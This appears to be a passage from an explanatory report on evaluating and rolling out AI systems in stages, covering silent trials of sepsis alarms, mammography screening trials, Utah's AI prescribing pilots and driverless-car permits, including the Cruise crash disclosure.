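| What to record | Every score, with its time, software version and setting; when staff first acted | The same, plus missing data, delays, crashes and alarms per shift | Harm, speed of response, workload, and how often staff overrule the system |
| Who labels the truth | Two specialists who can't see the scores, and a third to settle disagreements | The same specialists, for all alarms and a random sample of cleared cases | Assessors who don't know which group a case was in |
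| How long it runs | A few weeks of work, on at least a year of records | Until enough dangerous cases have occurred, often 3 to 12 months | Until the harm from a miss has had time to appear |
| What stops the project | A miss rate above the written limit | Much worse results than on old records, or more alarms than staff can answer | More harm with the system, or too little benefit to justify it |

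The length of a silent trial depends mostly on the base rate. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and 3% of them, or 30, develop sepsis. Measuring a miss rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 cases, or three months. Measuring it to within 5 points takes about 370, or a year.

The correct answer for each test case can be hard to establish because experts often disagree. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of software that reads tissue samples, suggests basing it on the consensus of several pathologists, extra laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient.

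Testing the system on old records takes the fewest resources of any step, but it is easy to get wrong. At each point in a case, the system should receive only the information that was in the record at that time. If its score jumps an hour after a doctor orders antibiotics for sepsis, the test shouldn't count that as a warning, because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Old records also favour whatever process produced them. A bank's files contain only the suspicious payments its existing process caught. New software that flags exactly those payments will get a perfect result, while software that also finds a fraud the bank overlooked will appear to have raised a false alarm. Somebody therefore has to investigate the cases where the old and new processes disagree.

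### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, the leading supplier of patient records software in US hospitals, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the hospitalisations.

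The researchers used the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

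Journalists often reported this as the model being right 63% of the time, which is a different measure. An AUC doesn't give a miss rate either, because it covers every possible alert setting. Michigan's counts at an alert score of 6 are more useful to a hospital.

| Michigan, 2018–19 | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
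| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations, so the same number of alerts given at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, compared with the model's 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of these septic patients, but not to 183 of them. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated in time.

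Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Wong told MedCity News, in *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021), that the model had in effect learned which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

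Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert score, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic also cited a Colorado study in which the model did better than that health system's existing warning score.

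The Colorado comparison is a fair point, since a hospital needs to know whether the model beats what it already has. The complaint about the setting is weaker, because an alert score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher score would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. No choice of alert score would have changed the AUC. Tuning the model might have helped, but in that case Epic's own figures weren't a good guide for a hospital that hadn't tuned it.

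Another Michigan study later tested whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones before they received treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

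The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. Researchers compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 patient visits from 2020 to 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because very sick patients look septic even when they aren't. A cancer centre would therefore learn little from a good result at a small community hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other models generally had lower AUCs in outside tests than in Epic's own.

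### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no single accepted definition. The spokesperson said the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that didn't exist when Epic built the first version. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' data.

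Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version to their own patients. The new version was clearly better at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was consistent with what Epic had reported. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

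To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert score at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
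| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan had to set its alert score at 14 to catch even 60% of its cases, so it would have missed many more than 40% if it had copied Emory's score of 37. The only way to discover this is to test the model locally.

The new model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so even these figures exclude patients who became septic before it could make reliable predictions. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%, though doctors had already ordered tests or treatment for many of them.

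As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Verification bias

A hospital examines the patients its alarm flags but rarely checks those it clears, so the alarm's misses tend to go unrecorded. Statisticians call this verification bias.

If an organisation stops checking for cases a system has missed, the system's recorded miss rate will fall even though the system is no better. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the alarm flags 60 of them. Doctors examine those 60 and confirm the diagnosis. They notice 10 of the other 40, and the remaining 30 go into the records as pneumonia or heart failure. The records show 70 cases of sepsis, of which the alarm caught 60, so its miss rate looks like 14% when it is really 40%. If the doctors had trusted the alarm completely and found none of the 40,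 its miss rate would have looked like zero.

The definition of the harm can also hide misses. Wong and colleagues applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They didn't count patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated, so the model's true miss rate could be higher than 40%.

A live alarm can help create the cases that are counted as its correct predictions. When it sounds, a nurse may ask for a culture and a doctor may start antibiotics as a precaution, which brings the patient closer to meeting the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance, although the old version had been prompting the same staff for years.

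The standard remedy is for specialists to examine a random sample of the cleared cases and scale up the number of misses they find. When misses are rare, a precise estimate requires many reviews. Suppose the alarm clears 10,000 patients, and specialists review 500 and find two with sepsis. Scaling up gives 40 misses, but with only two found, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 144. Specialists can get a better estimate from the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the patients who scored just below the alert setting, or who later died or went to intensive care. They then need to allow for the uneven sampling when they scale up.

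An organisation can also wait for the misses to come to light independently of the system. For example, a cancer that a screening programme overlooks will usually cause symptoms eventually.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial the alarm can't influence which patients get tests, because nobody sees it. Doctors can still miss sepsis for other reasons, so the hospital needs specialists to review some of the cleared cases. But the hospital can collect scores on current patients at almost no risk to them, provided that existing care continues unchanged.

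A good example is the trial that Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran before deciding whether to use Epic's revised sepsis model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The team trained the model on about 250,000 local visits, calculated how many patients the trial would need, and set its criteria for choosing alert scores in advance. From March to August 2024, the model scored adult patients at nine hospitals every 15 minutes and stored the results where clinicians couldn't see them. The trial covered 198,494 visits.

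The team then labelled the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. The definition most common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The one used for federal quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the one used for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A seller could report only the highest AUC without saying anything false.

Under the research definition, the setting that best balanced the two kinds of error missed 18% of cases and flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The revised model may therefore still rely partly on doctors' suspicions, although leaving out scores from after the orders for blood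 cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

The team checked its automatic labels against 35 randomly chosen patient records. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the error rate could still be about 8% even if all 35 labels were correct, which is high when only 3% of patients have the disease.

How a trial counts alarms can matter as much as the definition. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the revised model was running silently without local training. They first gave each patient a single score, the highest from the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for every true one.

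But nurses can receive more than one alarm per patient. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Many hospitals mute an alarm for a while after it sounds. Muting it for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced later ones that would have been true.

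A hospital could reasonably count patients if it uses the first alarm to put a patient on a watch list, but it should count alarms if it sends a nurse to the bedside for every alarm.

Silent trials also catch failures unrelated to definitions. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in babies. Its AUC dropped from 0.90 on old data to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. Without a silent trial, doctors would have been given those predictions on the ward. The developers found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

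Newer AI can also perform worse on new cases, if less dramatically. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* tested a system that reads doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes, the system did worse than it had on old records, and it matched human reviewers on the severity of the side effects in only 62% of the notes.

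*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British team ran a chest X-ray system in silent mode. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and to prepare the safety case that the National Health Service expects.

### What silent trials leave unmeasured

Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. A review led by Adelaide University found wide variation in how researchers ran them and what they measured, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some researchers reported technical scores of no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model had performed in a clinic. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to write guidance for them.

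A silent trial can record false alarms, but it can't show how staff will react to alarms, because they never hear one. In podcast remarks reported by MedCity News, the doctor Anand Habib described a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate set off false alarms from Epic's sepsis warning system two or three times a day. Nurses worried each time that they were failing the patient. Other nurses might have stopped reading the warnings.

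Staff may also become less watchful when the alarm does not sound. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of medical AI after its development and found only 18 that met their criteria. The problems in those studies included extra work for staff and signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement. Only a few had monitored a system in live use, most often in radiology.

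So the last step has to include the staff. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* says that once a model's alerts prompt people to act, the hospital has to test the whole arrangement of model and staff, ideally by randomly choosing who gets it. Close agreement between staff and the model is weak evidence that the model is right, since staff may also agree because they have stopped thinking about its output.

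Such a trial doesn't have to be enormous. In a trial published in 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland to ordinary care or to ordinary care plus a sepsis warning sent to doctors and a pharmacist. The typical patient in the warning group got antibiotics 2.3 hours after arriving, compared with 3 hours in the ordinary care group. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the software, but a hospital that copied both could reasonably hope for the combined effect. A much larger trial would be needed to show fewer deaths.

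### Two generations of mammography software

Breast cancer screening has already dealt with this problem twice, with opposite approaches to evidence. In the late 1990s companies began selling computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. US regulators approved the first product in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of such software in 2002, and most American clinics soon had it.

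Early studies had shown that computer-aided detection software could mark cancers that radiologists had overlooked on mammograms. It also marked a lot of healthy tissue, and few studies had measured how radiologists would respond to the marks. Fenton and colleagues did so in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), following 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. In those seven, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by about a fifth, with no clear increase in the cancers found.

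*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 600,000 later mammograms read by 271 radiologists. This was a broader test than the one at the seven clinics, which were new to the software and might not have been typical. It found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it missed more cancers when they had it. By then the software was costing the US health system more than $400 million a year.

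Swedish researchers tested modern AI on the same job in a randomised trial called MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* describes how, in the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. The trial enrolled 105,934 women and assigned half to each group.

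In early results, radiologists had 44% less reading work and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

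Counting interval cancers largely avoids verification bias, because a woman with a growing tumour will usually see a doctor whatever the software's result. Some of these cancers weren't visible at the screening, but random assignment should have divided those about equally between the groups.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. "Noninferior" means that the AI group's result was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, which is more than the trial can establish. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, numbers small enough to be compatible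 with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to almost 20% more.

The other results make a large hidden increase unlikely. Screening with AI caught about 80% of the cancers, compared with 74% for standard reading, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

The trial also tested the reduction in workload that a clinic would want. Radiologists in the AI group actually did fewer readings, so the results reflect any cancers missed for lack of a second reader. A Swedish screening programme using the same software has strong grounds to give low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so a clinic that wanted the software to clear some mammograms without a radiologist would need new evidence.

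## Handing over authority in stages

In a staged rollout, an organisation transfers authority to an AI system in steps and uses the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. For example, a clinic that wants software to clear some mammograms without a radiologist can gather part of the evidence it needs while a radiologist still reads every one. A gate is the written condition for moving on or going back.

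| Stage | Limits on scope | Gate to the next stage | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises only | Staff record their own decision before they see the system's | Both error rates within the written limits, on a number of dangerous cases fixed beforehand | Much worse results than in the silent trial |
| Acts after approval | Common kinds of case; unusual ones go straight to a person | No serious error in a fixed number of cases; approvers catch most planted errors | A serious error that an approver let through, or too many planted errors missed |
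| Acts, with every case reviewed later | Actions that people can still undo at the time of the review | No serious error in a larger fixed number of cases | One serious error, or a backlog of reviews |
| Acts, with a sample reviewed | The sites, kinds of case and software version already tested | Sampled and planted cases keep the upper bound under the limit; the fallback has worked in a drill | An error rate above the limit, or an update that hasn't passed a retest |
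| Acts alone | Cases where a miss does little harm or a separate check follows | None; the authority expires unless new tests renew it | Any serious miss, or a failed test with planted cases |

Many functions should never reach the last row. Some can't use the middle row either, because later review protects people only if somebody can still undo the action. A doctor who finds a wrong acne prescription the next morning can phone the patient, but a guard who learns a day later that the scanner missed a knife can't do much about it.

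Approvers should also see a random share of the cases that the system dismissed, not only the actions it proposes.

### Writing the gate before the results

By the end of a stage, an organisation has usually paid for licences, trained its staff and promised savings. If the system and the staff agreed on 93% of cases and nobody set a minimum beforehand, 93% will probably seem good enough. If the organisation wrote down a minimum of 95% in advance, a manager who wants to go ahead at 93% has to overrule it openly, even though 95% may not be the right number.

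The gate must also specify how many cases to count, who judges whether an error occurred, and how serious an error must be to count. Otherwise people can argue about these after seeing which answer lets the project continue. The conditions for returning to an earlier stage need even more care, because someone will have to apply them just after an accident, when the supplier is likely to be arguing that it was a special case.

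Time in service is a poor basis for giving a system more authority because it doesn't measure how often the system has faced danger. Suppose two courthouses each run a weapons scanner for six months without a miss, but people bring 30 weapons to one and 180 to the other. By the rule of three, the highest plausible miss rate is nearly 10% at the first courthouse and less than 2% at the second. The Therac-25 in Tyler had run for two years before its first serious overdose.

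A minimum period is still useful alongside a minimum number of cases, because some harm takes months to appear and some conditions are seasonal. For example, a system that starts in June hasn't yet had to deal with people in winter coats.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported three stages of physician review and a starting price of $4.99 a month. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients answer health questions, upload photographs of their faces, and then check in every week.

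ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 or so patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers pilots in which companies test AI under relaxed state rules, says that two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy or severe acne, for which the software must refuse or refer the patient to a doctor. The final stage requires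 a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

The separate rule on hard stops is an important strength of this gate because it keeps serious disagreements from going unnoticed among minor ones. A 95% agreement rate alone would allow 25 disagreements in 500 cases, which is fine if they concern the strength of a cream but not if they concern pregnancy.

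If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 with no serious error, it could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean seriously wrong prescriptions for 60 of every 10,000 patients. For acne creams, this is probably tolerable. The system can choose only from a short list of low-risk treatments, the most likely harm is sore skin, and a patient who gets a rash can stop using the cream. The weekly check-ins should also reveal many of the problems.

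The figures are much less reassuring for hard stops, because few cases call for one. If 2% of applicants are pregnant or have another condition that should stop the software, the first 100 patients include about two of them. Even if the software catches both, the upper bound on its miss rate is 78%. Among 500 patients there would be about ten, and catching them all would lower the bound to 26%. The company could get a much tighter bound in a week by having testers apply with made-up pregnancies and photographs of severe acne.

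Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also says clinicians agreed with over 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If the 10,000 test cases included 200 that should have been stopped, and the software stopped them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%. That would be better evidence on the main danger than the whole live pilot could provide, but an agreement rate isn't enough to tell whether the software achieved that result.

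### Prescription renewals

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions, starting in January 2026. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out similar stages for much riskier drugs.

| | Nolla | Doctronic, original terms |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne creams | Renewals of drugs for chronic conditions |
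| Approval before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Every case reviewed afterwards | About 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Sample reviewed | Weekly | 5–10% each month |
| Upper bound if reviewers find no serious error before issue | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper bound if they find none afterwards | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Doctronic's numbers are weaker evidence than they first appear because they cover so many drugs. Mello (2026) counts 192 in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The list includes two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. If a patient's kidneys have started to fail, renewing a blood thinner at the old dose can cause serious bleeding, while wrongly refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke. For such drugs, an upper bound of 0.6% or even 0.3% on the serious error rate is too high. Lowering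 it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error, all involving those drugs or very similar ones.

The agreement also listed measures, such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no passing scores. In effect, the written condition for moving to the next stage was reaching the 250th patient. Like a fixed waiting period, that condition doesn't depend on how well the system performs.

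Utah has since improved this process. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. These separate reviews help a lot, although 250 prescriptions for a group that contains both aspirin and apixaban could be mostly for aspirin. A shorter list of drugs would also help. The shortest list in Utah's renewal pilots has about 20 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about 12 per drug.

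Doctronic's initial evidence was about a different task. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive and co-founder were among the study's authors. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor last looked.

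Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 28% of cases went to a physician, for reasons such as overdue blood tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

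The AI looks worse when judged by its miss rate. Of every 100 requests, it referred 28 to a doctor and recommended renewing 72, and doctors disagreed with six or seven of those 72 recommendations. If the doctors were right each time and all 28 referrals were necessary, the AI missed about 19% of the requests that needed a doctor's attention. If some referrals were unnecessary, the miss rate was higher.

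*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) notes that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. That would lower the miss rate to about 7%. But the second review covers only cases where the physician and the AI disagreed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the state's medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because nobody rechecks the cases where the two agreed and may both have been wrong. With a gate at 95%, as in the acne pilot, Doctronic would fail on the agreement rate before the second review and pass on the rate after it, so the gate has to specify which rate counts.

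The disagreements may not have mattered much. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It had no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients.

The human alternative isn't very thorough either. Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that doctors' offices often approve renewals in batches, with little review of recent tests, though it acknowledges that precise national data are limited. This supports trying an AI, but it more strongly supports measuring how well the offices do. Without that measurement, nobody knows whether 91% agreement is lower than the rate at which two doctors would agree with each other.

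Eleven of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The board's chair told ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that members had learned of the pilot from the news. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer about the current stage, but the board was also worried about later stages. In July, the company said it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the state.

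Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that in pilots like these human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Every successful staged rollout ends that way, so the objection must be about whether the remaining review is enough. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, and 1% are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample would contain 50 prescriptions, and in about six months out of ten it would include none of the 10 wrong ones. It would be better to review a fixed number of cases than a fixed percentage, and to review more prescriptions for the riskiest drugs.

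### Driverless cars in California

Companies have been handing driving over to software in stages for years. California has required permits to test self-driving cars since 2014. At first, every car had to have a safety driver who could take over, but in 2018 the state began allowing tests without one. A company now needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to offer the cars to the public. The state's utilities commission separately decides which companies may carry passengers and charge them.

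The order of the stages is sensible, but the requirements for moving from one to the next have been fairly weak. The DMV has relied largely on what companies certify about their own cars. For years the best-known public measure was the number of disengagements, or times when the software handed back control or the safety driver took it. A company can lower that number without improving the software, by driving on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in.

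In 2025 California's DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A minimum number of miles is a better requirement than a minimum number of months, but 50,000 isn't many. A car that caused an injury every 250,000 miles on average would have about an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without causing one. The proposal was more useful for scaling back authority already granted, since it would let the DMV restrict a company's speeds, areas, weather or fleet size without suspending its permit. Police have had no driver to ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but under a 2024 law they can send the company a notice starting in July 2026.

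### Cruise's crash and suspension

In August 2023 the utilities commission let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had complained that the cars got in the way of its engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, misread the crash as a side impact, and then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision. It dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a human driver by then, but its engineers had evidently not prepared the software for someone trapped under the car.

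By the time Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day, many people at the company knew that the car had dragged the woman. The employees played a video of the crash, but the DMV later said it had not seen the part that showed the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the employees had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the crash, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody mentioned the dragging.

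On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Pulling over after a crash is usually right, and Cruise could fix the fault with a software update. The incomplete disclosure was harder to repair, because a regulator can't apply a rule for withdrawing authority if the company leaves out the facts that would trigger it. The rules for each stage should therefore require companies to submit raw data, such as the full video, and an incomplete report should itself be grounds for returning the system to an earlier stage.

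### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, expanded slowly. It started in a suburb of Phoenix, added other cities one at a time, and did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025.

Waymo has also published much more evidence than its competitors. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By June 2025 the total had reached 96 million miles, and Waymo reported 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 91% fewer with a serious injury.

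Waymo chose the comparison, and its figures for human drivers depend on estimates of how many crashes are never reported to the police. But a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims over 25 million miles, also found a large difference, with 92% fewer injury claims. Other people file those claims, so Waymo can't decide which ones count. Differences this large are unlikely to come entirely from the method.

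The mileage was still too low to conclude much about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have killed about one person in 96 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that adequate evidence would require 275 million miles without a death.

A system with a good average safety record can also have a specific fault. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, including several after the company had updated the software to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software that December. If approval for the next stage had depended only on the overall crash rate, this fault would not have prevented it.

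### Removing safety staff elsewhere

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car. Texas required no state permit at the time. That October, Elon Musk said he expected to remove the employees from the cars in much of the city by the end of the year. In January 2026, Tesla began giving rides in a few cars with nobody watching from inside, and said it would increase their share over time.

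Tesla was prudent to start with a few cars, but the target it gave the public was a date. It had not published a comparison like Waymo's for its robotaxis, and it had asked the federal government to keep its descriptions of their crashes confidential. Tesla may have had good internal evidence, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had met a safety standard or only a deadline.

Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. Aurora said it didn't need the observer for safety, but it could comply quickly because it still had trained people and its trucks still had driver's seats.

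### Whether early human review proves anything

All of these rollouts depend on people checking the system in the early stages, and people are often bad at it. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next one closely, just as programmers get tired of approving an AI coding tool's commands. A high agreement rate may therefore be weak evidence that the system is reliable.

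In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was officially at a cautious early stage, with a human in control. But the safety driver had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show, so nobody was supervising the car.

Reviews by fallible reviewers are still useful if the organisation measures what share of serious errors the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, finding none in 500 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the serious error rate, instead of 0.6%. In general, the corrected bound is the original bound divided by the share of serious errors that reviewers catch.

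An organisation can estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose it adds 40 wrong prescriptions to the doctors' queue, blocks them from reaching a pharmacy, and finds that the doctors catch 34. Their true catch rate could be as low as 72%, which raises the upper bound on the system's error rate after 500 clean cases to about 0.8%. That small increase is worth accepting for evidence that the doctors were paying attention. Airports already test their screeners in a similar way by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Uber could have measured its drivers' attention even more easily with the cameras inside its cars, but federal investigators found that managers rarely checked the footage.

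Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer. Under Utah's rule of two independent physicians, if both record their decisions separately and without seeing the AI's, the state learns how often doctors agree with each other. It needs that rate to interpret how often they agree with the AI.

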